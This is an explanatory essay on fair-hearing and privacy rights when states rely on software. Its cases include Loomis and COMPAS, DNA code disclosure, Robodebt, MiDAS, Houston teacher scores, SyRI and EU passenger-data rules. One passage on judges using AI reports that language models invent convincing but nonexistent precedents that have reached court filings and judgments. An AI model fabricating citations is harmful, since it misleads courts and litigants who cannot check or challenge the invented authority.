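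The judges accepted that the state could use electronic evidence from an intelligence service, and acknowledged that secretive organisations are hard to prosecute. They objected to how the Turkish courts had handled the ByLock data, but did not decide whether it was accurate. According to Global Law Experts, the raw data was not in the case file, and the courts disregarded Yalçınkaya's request for disclosure. He had also asked for an independent examination, but the courts neither ordered one nor explained why not. The Grand Chamber noted that electronic evidence is easier to alter than other evidence and harder for judges to assess, so such safeguards were needed more.

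There were good reasons to want that examination. The official count of people who had downloaded ByLock fell from over a million to 215,000, then 102,000, then 91,000, according to a post on the ECHR Blog (2023). The post treats the drop as a sign of unreliable data, though it could also show that investigators were removing errors. In December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor announced that other apps had sent 11,480 people to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. Someone still on the list cannot check whether the state has made an error in their own case unless they, or an expert they trust, can see the underlying records.

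The judgment has had limited effect in Turkey. The Court told the government to deal with the problem across the whole system, but in September 2024 a Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again. Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Court found that Turkey had violated 239 more people's right to a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights' *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye* (2025) awarded them neither damages nor costs. The judges considered the finding of a violation sufficient and said the best remedy would be to reopen the trials, which sends these applicants back to the Turkish courts.

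The EU's Court of Justice has set a firmer rule for a similar problem. French police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and refused to reveal their method because it was a national defence secret. In April 2024 the court held that national courts must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to weigh heavily in the findings of fact. Both conditions must hold, so judges can still admit the data if they think the defendant is able to comment on it effectively.

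### Whether the defence may read the code

When a private company owns the software, the reason for withholding it is usually a trade secret. American courts have argued about this mostly over programs that interpret DNA. A sample from a gun or a door handle often contains DNA from several people, and software estimates how strongly it points to the suspect. It calculates

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{sample} \mid \text{suspect contributed})}{P(\text{sample} \mid \text{suspect did not contribute})}$$

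A ratio of a million means that the sample is a million times more probable if the suspect contributed to it than if they did not. The program must assume how many people left DNA and how often parts of a profile drop out, and different assumptions lead to different ratios. In a New York murder case in 2016, one program's result implicated the defendant, but a rival program's result from the same evidence was inconclusive, and the judge excluded the first result.

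In 2015 a Californian appeal court refused to let a murder defendant see the source code of a DNA program called TrueAllele, because he had not shown that he needed it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure of the same program's code under a protective order, which lets defence experts read the code but not share it. The vendor had argued that reading the 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, and that studies of the program's results were a better test.

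The vendor is right that a program's accuracy should first be tested on samples whose contributors are known, but tests cover only the conditions that the testers thought of. Two other DNA programs had faults that were not easy to see from outside. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland admitted that a coding fault in STRmix, which is widely used, had affected results in 60 criminal cases. In New York, after a federal judge ordered disclosure of the city laboratory's own program, a defence expert found that it sometimes discarded data, which the published descriptions did not mention.

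Software evidence can remain usable after its code is disclosed. In a 2008 case, experts examined the code of a breath-test machine for New Jersey's Supreme Court and found defects. The court still accepted most of the machine's results, with corrections. Disclosure under a protective order does the vendor little harm, so a trade secret is a weak reason to refuse it when a defendant faces prison.

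Face recognition often leads police to a suspect without ever appearing in the evidence at trial. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches. Software had matched a blurry still from the shop's video to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives put the licence photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she chose Williams. He spent about thirty hours in custody for a crime he had no part in.

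The software had searched for a face that resembled the thief's, so a witness comparing the same faces was likely to be misled too, and the line-up was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. The risk of a wrong match grows with the size of the database. If a program wrongly matches one photograph in 100,000, a search of ten million produces about 100 wrong matches, and if the thief's picture is not in the database, all the matches are wrong. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a match.

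Defendants can't challenge a face recognition search they don't know about. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), police investigating a robbery identified a suspect through New York's face recognition system and then showed his photograph to witnesses. The New Jersey appeal court held that he was entitled to information about the system, including its error rates. The court reasoned that this could help him attack the identification, even though the prosecution did not plan to use the match itself as evidence.

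### State v. Loomis and the secret score

Many courts in the United States consult risk scores at sentencing to estimate what a defendant may do next. The leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses defendants' criminal records and a long questionnaire to score their likelihood of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all the risk scales, which the judge mentioned when sentencing him to six years in prison.

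Loomis argued that the sentence breached his right to due process, the American counterpart of a fair trial. The company treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so he could not test whether the score was scientifically valid. The score described people with similar answers rather than him, though he had a right to an individualized sentence. The program also took his sex into account.

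The court rejected all three arguments. It dismissed the secrecy argument because Loomis had the report, had answered the questions himself and could check the rest against public records. It held that a score based on group data would breach due process if the score decided the sentence, but found that the judge had relied on independent factors and would have imposed the same sentence without the score. It also accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a formula that ignored sex would be less accurate, and it found no sign that the judge had counted Loomis's sex against him.

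The court also set conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the factor that decides whether a person can safely stay in the community. They must explain which other factors support the sentence. Every report must carry written warnings that the method is a trade secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that studies have questioned whether it overstates the risk of minority offenders. (The best-known of these came from ProPublica, an American news organisation.)

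The reasoning on secrecy is the weakest part of the judgment. Suppose one formula gives two points for each previous arrest and one for having no job, while another gives one point for each arrest and four for having no job. A defendant with two arrests and no job scores 5 under the first formula and 6 under the second. A defendant with three arrests and a job scores 6 and 3. Both can confirm that their answers are correct, but neither can find out which formula ranked them or argue that it gives unemployment too much weight. Freeman (2016) concluded in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process.

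The warnings may not help much either. They include no estimate of how far a given score is likely to be wrong, so a judge who is told to be careful cannot easily know how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The court had refused to let the company file a brief explaining the tool.

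The strongest defence of the ruling is that judges assess risk anyway, often by instinct, and nobody can inspect how they weigh the factors. The evidence on judges' errors partly supports this defence, but it is a reason to use a score, not to keep the formula secret. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which was right in roughly 65% of cases. If such a simple formula does as well, a court loses little accuracy by insisting on one that the defence can read.

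The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so *Loomis* still stands in Wisconsin, and it has influenced courts in other states. Canada's Supreme Court was stricter in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). A Métis prisoner objected that the prison service had never checked whether its risk tools worked for Indigenous people, and the court held that the service had broken its statutory duty to use accurate information. The Wisconsin court had noted a similar gap and asked for a written warning.

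In Europe, the presumption of innocence would probably not decide a challenge to a risk score used in sentencing. The Strasbourg Court applies the presumption mainly to the charge itself, which the trial court has already found proved by the time of sentencing, even though a longer sentence for crimes that a person may commit in future seems to offend against it. The other guarantees of Article 6 also apply at sentencing, so a defendant would have better prospects arguing that he could not test the score, or that the judge gave no reason for accepting it. Wagner, who led the Council of Europe's work on algorithms, also warned in the 2017 draft *Study on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* that people may be less likely to question prejudice in a program that police regard as neutral than prejudice in an officer's decision.

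### Judges who use AI

Some judges now use chatbots when writing judgments, which raises the question of whether Article 6 entitles people to a human judge. The article never uses the word "human", since its drafters had no reason to. The argument for such a right starts from the requirement of an independent tribunal "established by law". In a 2020 case from Iceland, the Grand Chamber held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, meaning both technical competence and moral integrity. A program has no integrity to assess, and nobody can discipline it. It may also depend on the company that updates it, which could change how the program decides cases without any parliament or court knowing.

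The main argument against such a right is that slow justice breaches Article 6 too. Courts in several European countries take years over simple claims, and a program that settled small debts in a day would help people who now get nothing. The American law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2019 that if an AI's written opinions persuade expert readers as well as a good judge's do, it should not matter what produced them.

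The European Court of Human Rights already lets officials who are not judges impose small fines, provided that the person can take the case to a court able to decide it afresh. A state could try to defend automated first decisions in minor cases in the same way. But many people never appeal, because they lack money, time or confidence, so the automated decision would often be final. The rule therefore protects people only if appealing is cheap and a human judge decides the case afresh.

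Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers (an unpaid expert who reports to the UN), argued in a 2025 report to the General Assembly that people should have access to a human judge. She warned against buying AI as a quick fix for underfunded courts, and wanted judges to decide whether and how courts use AI. A ministry or vendor that chooses a judge's research tool can influence which precedents the judge sees, and governments are often parties to the cases those judges hear.

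Colombia's Constitutional Court had already ruled on a judgment that quoted ChatGPT. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena ordered a health insurer to cover the costs of an autistic child's treatment without charging the family fees. He asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether autistic minors are exempt from therapy fees, and copied the answers into his ruling. The Constitutional Court held in judgment T-323 of 2024 that he had not violated due process, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before consulting the chatbot. But it said that judges must disclose such use, check what the program produces and never let it replace their own reasoning. It also ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines, which that body did in December 2024.

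The ruling depends on whether the judge wrote the reasons before or after asking a chatbot. Outsiders can rarely verify this, since either order can produce the same text. Disclosure is therefore the more useful condition, because the losing party then at least knows what to look for.

A chatbot can also make a hearing unfair when a judge uses it to find facts. In a Dutch case from June 2024, a judge in Gelderland used ChatGPT to help estimate the average life of solar panels in a dispute between neighbours. Article 6 entitles both sides to comment on the evidence before the court relies on it, but neither neighbour could question a figure that first appeared in the judgment. Judges who look things up online create the same problem, although a web page at least has an author and stays the same long enough for someone to check it.

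The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled yet on a judge's use of AI. On 20 November 2026, its president, Mattias Guyomar, told a conference of European lawyers that courts must provide "judicial safeguards that place the human being always at the centre of attention" (European Court of Human Rights, *President delivers closing remarks at conference on digital justice and fundamental rights*, 2026). His statement of principle is not binding, but the Court's existing rules on giving reasons and on evidence would already cover the worst cases.

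In the worst cases so far, AI tools have invented precedents. Language models can produce a convincing case name, date and quotation for a ruling that no court gave. Lawyers began filing such citations in 2023, and courts in many countries responded with practice directions and fines. Fabricated material later appeared in judgments too. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out incorrect quotations and facts. Both told a Senate inquiry that October that a member of staff had used an AI tool and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

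An invented precedent defeats the purpose of a reasoned judgment, since the losing party cannot find the case, distinguish it or show that the judge misread it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial court in Georgia had relied on two fictitious cases when it refused to reopen a divorce. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the judge had signed it, a common practice in American courts. When the wife appealed, the lawyer defended the order with a brief full of further citations that were fictitious or irrelevant. The appeal court set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. No safeguard in the trial court had caught the fictitious cases, so the order would have stood if the wife had not appealed.

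## Fair hearings in benefit, debt and employment decisions

Most people wronged by software never stand trial. They lose a benefit or a job, or receive a bill, and an official acts on the program's result long before any judge hears about it. Article 6 can help them because it covers disputes over "civil rights and obligations" as well as criminal charges. But the Strasbourg Court has decided case by case what that phrase includes, and it has excluded tax and immigration, two areas where governments rely heavily on software.

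### Where Article 6 stops

The Court extended Article 6 to welfare benefits gradually. It applied the article to a sickness allowance that resembled private insurance in *Feldbrugge v. the Netherlands* (1986), and to a disability benefit for which the claimant had paid no contributions in *Salesi v. Italy* (1993). Dismissal from a private job also concerns a civil right, and since *Vilho Eskelinen and Others v. Finland* (2007) most civil servants can rely on Article 6 too.

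In *Maaouia v. France* (2000), the Grand Chamber held that decisions to admit, keep out or deport foreigners do not concern civil rights under Article 6. A year later, in *Ferrazzini v. Italy*, it excluded ordinary tax disputes too, by 11 votes to 6, because it saw taxation as part of the core of state power. (Tax surcharges are an exception, since the Court treats them as criminal penalties.) So a British family that loses child benefit over bad flight data can insist on an Article 6 hearing, but a family whose income tax the same office miscalculates cannot. This difference is hard to justify, since both families lost money to an official error.

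Article 13, on effective remedies, fills part of the gap because a tax bill or a demand to repay a benefit interferes with possessions, which the Convention's first protocol protects. In *Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018), an employment office mistakenly kept paying a woman unemployment benefit after her entitlement ran out, then claimed the money back with interest. The Court found a violation because the state had made her bear the whole cost of its own error, although she had acted in good faith and had hardly anything to live on. Article 13 is weaker than Article 6, though, because the authority that hears the complaint need not be a court.

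Article 41 of the EU Charter gives people a right to good administration. Officials must hear them before deciding against them, let them see their file and give reasons. The article binds only EU bodies, but the Court of Justice applies much the same requirements to national authorities when they implement EU law, for example in VAT and asylum cases. Article 47 of the Charter also guarantees a fair hearing in those cases and is not limited to civil rights. For some automated decisions, data protection law adds a right to an explanation.

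Outside Europe, people depend mostly on national law. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process, and American courts count benefits already granted and secure public jobs as property. Australia's constitution has no such clause, so the people billed under Robodebt had to argue mainly about what the welfare statute allowed.

### Robodebt

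Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on the amount. The tax office's income figures cover longer periods, often a whole year. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services used a program that spread a person's tax-office income evenly over the fortnights of the period and compared the result with the person's reported earnings. If the person had reported less, the program inferred an overpayment.

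Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and draws benefits for the second half.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real income | A$2,000 each | nothing |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |

Under a simplified benefit rule, the payment is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone with no income gets A$500, and someone who earns A$1,000 gets A$50. The program would calculate that the person had been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a debt of A$5,850. The person actually owes nothing. The tax record is correct and the person reported honestly, so the whole error comes from dividing the year's income by 26.

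Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. The Federal Court of Australia said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that this should have been obvious to the minister and senior officials. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to Peter Whiteford's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), written after he reported on averaging to the public inquiry.

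The program sent the recipient a letter asking for information to explain the difference, rather than having an official follow up its estimate. If the answer was missing or insufficient, the department declared a debt based on the averaged income. A government that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but here the recipient had to disprove it, often with payslips from years before. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the early letters were unclear and left out the phone number of the team handling the cases.

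The department then took the money from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors to pursue some people. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

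Recipients could go to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. The department accepted each loss without appealing but kept averaging everyone else's income. A right to a hearing like the one in Article 6 would therefore not have been enough by itself, because each win cancelled only one debt. The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. In 2021 the court declared debts under the scheme invalid where the department had relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person earned a steady income.

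At that point Justice Bernard Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He approved a settlement of about A$112 million and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would need new legislation, but that the proposal put to cabinet had indicated none was necessary. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry made 57 recommendations.

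Its evidence led the claimants' lawyers to appeal against the 2021 class action settlement and add a claim for misfeasance in public office, alleging that officials knowingly or recklessly abused their power. The government agreed to settle in September 2025, so the misfeasance claim never went to trial. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. He also admitted a new group of claimants who had developed a psychiatric illness after a death connected to a Robodebt.

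About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily (2026). After the litigation funder takes its A$35 million, the average payment would be roughly A$3,500. Information Age reported that lawyers valued both settlements, together with the refunded or cancelled debts, at more than A$2.4 billion. The class action could recover people's money, but an inquiry with the power to demand cabinet papers was needed to show what officials had known.

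### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had already made the same averaging mistake with weekly earnings. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and asked employers to list a claimant's earnings for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter. If an employer gave only a total, the program divided it by 13, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A worker who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have earned $500 every week and to have hidden those earnings in each of the eight weeks. This kind of error led to a finding of fraud, rather than the debt it produced in Australia.

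MiDAS sent flagged claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, and the possible answers included "I needed the money". Failing to return the form, or choosing certain answers, led to a finding of fraud. According to the claimants' complaint, as summarised by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the form also did not state what the agency suspected, claimants had ten days to answer, and the penalty was four times the benefits at issue. The agency sent the forms to online accounts that many people had stopped using after they found work.

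In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases alone, and it later reviewed every case in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
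| --- | --- | --- |
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the often-quoted figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The program may have sent investigators different kinds of cases from those it decided alone, so the table does not show exactly how much investigators helped. But nearly half the findings made with investigators involved were still wrong.

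The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The program had often found a real overpayment and then assumed the intent that would make it fraud. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim count of the cases that staff had handled, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

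In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, one of the people affected, that he owed $19,910 for fraud. He protested on time through its website, but in June 2015 it took his tax refund. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. Bauserman sued for damages, and the agency argued that the unemployment statute already gave him a remedy.

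In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices sided with Bauserman. They held that people can claim money from the state for a breach of Michigan's constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The statutory appeals decide whether someone qualifies for benefits, but in the majority's view they do not make up for taking property without notice or a hearing. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that courts may stop unconstitutional conduct but only the legislature may create a right to damages.

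The decision mattered because an agency that only has to return what it wrongly took can seize money first and check later at almost no risk. The justices had to assume the truth of Bauserman's allegations, which were never tested at trial because the state agreed in October 2022 to settle for $20 million. A court gave final approval in January 2024. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the settlement covered only people who had paid the agency or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard, a smaller group than the 40,000 or so whom the agency had wrongly accused.

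### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

Claimants in Michigan and Australia who found out about the averaging could at least redo the calculation, but teachers in Houston, Texas, could not redo theirs. From 2011 their school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average. It divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorts teachers into five bands. The lowest band covered scores below about −2, so a teacher with −2.01 was rated "well below" average and one with −1.99 only "below".

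In 2012 the Houston Independent School District set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It removed 20% to 25% of them in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss their claim that the process was unfair.

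SAS kept its formulas and code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access than a teacher would get. Because the program compares teachers with one another, correcting one score could change all the others, and the district told teachers that it would not rerun the analysis to fix one mistake because of the cost. Smith relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and won because nobody had kept their urine samples for retesting. He reasoned that a teacher's score is even harder to check than a urine test.

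Smith rejected the district's argument that due process would force SAS to give up its trade secrets. He wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This is a better answer than the one in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court allowed a secret formula to play a part in sentencing as long as it did not decide the sentence. Houston had also described the score as one factor among several, but Smith doubted that any hearing officer would feel free to ignore the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

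The teachers lost their other claims. They argued that the scores were irrational, but their own expert agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and the constitution lets governments use imprecise measures. The ruling therefore does not prevent a district from rating teachers by algorithm if the teachers can check the result. In October 2017 the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they cannot verify. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended dismissals based on the scores in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

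### BOSCO and the right to read the code

Spanish electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to decide which households qualify for the *bono social*, a discount for poorer and other vulnerable customers. The company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO compares them with official records, and the company passes on the result. Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, built its own calculator to help people apply and concluded that BOSCO was rejecting some eligible applicants, including widowed pensioners.

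In 2018 Civio asked for the source code. Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld that decision, citing intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. The judges held that intellectual property does not automatically outweigh the public's right to know how the state decides on social rights. They also gave little weight to the security argument, partly because outside scrutiny can help find weaknesses in a program.

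The government owned BOSCO, which made the case easier than Houston's, where a private vendor owned the code. The judgment rests on the law on access to public information, so Civio, a foundation, could bring the case without having been refused a discount itself. This is useful because few applicants could read source code, and an organisation that finds one faulty rule can help everyone it affects. But Civio waited seven years for the ruling, and reading the code cannot show whether the official records about a particular household are right.

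### Four failures in common

The cases differ in what the authority decided, but they went wrong at similar points.

| | Notice | Reasons | Checking the calculation | Effect before review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Unclear letters | An income gap, with averaging poorly explained | Needed old payslips | Deductions and seized refunds |
| MiDAS | Often in an unused online account | A form that did not state the suspicion | Needed weekly figures from the employer | Seized refunds and wages |
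| Houston | Teachers saw their scores | A general account of the method | Impossible without the vendor's code and other teachers' data | Teachers left before any hearing |
| BOSCO | Applicants heard the result | A result without the calculation | Code secret until the 2025 ruling | No discount in the meantime |

These failures compound one another. A claimant who doesn't see the letter will miss the deadline, and one who gets it but can't tell what the program did has nothing specific to dispute. By the time someone reviews the decision, the person has usually lost the money or the job and has to fight to get it back without an income. Dutch parents whom the tax authority ordered to repay childcare benefits were in much the same position.

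The third of the four is probably the easiest to fix, because a letter can set out a calculation. If the Robodebt letters had included the words "we assumed you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year", most recipients would have seen the mistake at once.

### The authorities' defence

Agencies defend these systems as a way to save money, decide cases consistently and control fraud, and some of this is fair. Public money is limited, and no office can interview every claimant. MiDAS was supposed to "increase timeliness and quality", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. Many of the people it accused had received too much in benefits. Human officials also make mistakes. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions that people appealed, though people mostly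 appeal when they think they have a good case.

The results contradict the argument from cost. The Australian government had to repay the money it had recovered and pay compensation as well, and Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million before it paid the $20 million settlement. The savings had looked large partly because the agencies counted wrong debts as money saved and left out the cost of checking, which they had moved onto claimants. When Michigan's own staff reviewed the cases, they often struggled to get weekly wage figures from employers, and a former employee with ten days to answer had much less chance of getting them.

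A program applies one rule to everyone, whereas two clerks may read the same payslip differently. This consistency is an advantage when the rule is right, but in Australia a program applied a wrong rule to everyone for four years while a tribunal kept pointing out the error. Houston's scores were not even consistent in the way that mattered to teachers, because correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

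A suspicious income gap is a good reason for an agency to ask questions, but treating the gap as proof of fraud is a problem, particularly because a large share of flags can be false when fraud is rare. Michigan could have recovered genuine overpayments without accusing anyone of fraud.

The strongest legal defence is that people could appeal before they lost anything. This defence succeeded in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in 2023. Two MiDAS supervisors claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The four claimants still in the case had each received a questionnaire and notices, had 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal after that, and lost money only months or years later. The judges held that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices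 were unconstitutional, but did not decide whether they were.

The agency's review suggests that those appeals did little to protect claimants in general. Claimants had appealed 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud cases from the period, about 7%. The agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Most of the errors therefore never reached a judge, and they came to light only because a congressman, the press and a group of claimants forced the agency to re-examine the cases.

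## Privacy: linking government records, scoring travellers and recognising faces

The claimants the Michigan agency accused at least had a decision they could challenge. Most people whose records go through such a program have no hearing to ask for, because the program compares their files and finds nothing odd, so no official makes a decision about them.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private life. The European Court of Human Rights treats storing and comparing personal data as an interference with that right, whatever the comparison finds. The state must then show that the interference has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police keeping the DNA of people who had not been convicted, the Court said that a state pioneering a new technology has a special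 responsibility to strike the right balance between the technology's benefits and private life.

### SyRI, a risk model nobody could check

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system) to find people likely to be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. Under a law in force from 2014, a city, the tax office and other agencies could jointly ask the social affairs minister to run it. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions and health insurance. The Hague District Court, which reviewed the law, found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not qualify (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

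A foundation linked the files, replaced names with codes and checked them against a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and a preset cut-off determined who counted as a potential hit. The foundation then restored those people's names, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate chose whom to report as worth investigating. A report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to tell people that they had been reported.

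Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued, describing SyRI as a dragnet that used self-learning software. The government replied that SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, but it would not disclose the warning signs, because people might then change their behaviour to avoid them. The judges therefore could not tell which description was right.

The court agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, given undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It did not require the government to prove beforehand that SyRI worked, although the claimants said its projects had produced nothing. It left open whether the law was clear enough to pass the first step of the test.

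The court found SyRI disproportionate. Without the indicators or evidence of how officials had validated the model, a person could hardly contest a report, and the court could not rule out that the model linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. That risk was more serious because the government had run SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data in advance.

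The court did not forbid linking records or scoring people. It objected to secrecy without safeguards to make up for it, so a government could apparently keep some indicators secret if an independent body tested the model. The Dutch government did not appeal. In 2024 the Senate passed a wider law on data-sharing between agencies, which campaigners had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### Air passengers and criteria set in advance

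A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking records for flights between the EU and other countries to a national police unit. The records include names, routes, and payment and luggage details. The unit checks passengers against police databases and against criteria that might describe how a drug courier travels, such as buying a one-way ticket in cash the day before. Belgium extended the scheme to flights, trains and buses within the EU, and a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged it.

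In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted its powers as limited to what is strictly necessary. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) allows states to apply the directive to all journeys within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The police unit may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. After six months, it may keep only the records of passengers whom objective evidence connects with terrorism or serious crime.

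The judges knew that officials had checked the automated matches from 2018 and 2019 by hand and found at least five out of six to be mistaken, as one would expect when genuine suspects are rare among passengers. The court therefore required a person to review each match before the police act on it, and required criteria that count evidence in a passenger's favour as well as evidence against.

The directive calls the criteria "pre-determined", and the court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the judgment, which bans software "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". The court also worried that opaque software could keep passengers from finding out why it had flagged them, so they couldn't challenge the result.

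The scope of the ban is less clear. It plainly covers a model that keeps adjusting its own weights, but a police unit might argue that a model trained once, frozen and approved by an official has criteria set in advance. If that model has ten thousand weights, though, the official cannot explain a match any better than the passenger can, so the worry about remedies still applies. The safer reading is that a person must be able to state the criteria. Despite the ban, the campaign group EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that the directive had survived at all.

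### Police data-mining in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and called it hessenDATA. The following year the state passed a law to authorise it. The platform drew on three police databases, phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and police messages. Officers used it to look for links between people, places and events. By late 2022 it had 2,099 authorised users, who used it in about 14,000 cases a year, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023).

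Hesse had a serious argument for linking its records. Between 2000 and 2007 a neo-Nazi group, the NSU, killed ten people in several German states, and investigators failed to connect the murders to the group. Hesse said that separate databases, each with its own users and rules, hid the warning signs in cases like this.

The Constitutional Court agreed that better analysis was a legitimate aim and that police may in principle use such software. It applied the right to informational self-determination, which German judges derive from the constitution and which works much like Article 8. Its main finding was that analysing stored data is an interference of its own, on top of the original collection. The more the analysis can reveal, the more the police must show first:

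| What the analysis can do | What the police need |
| --- | --- |
| Build detailed profiles of movements, behaviour or relationships, or expose uninvolved people to investigation | Specific facts pointing to a danger, and a threat to something as important as life or liberty |
| Intrude less, because the law limits the data or the methods | One of the two |
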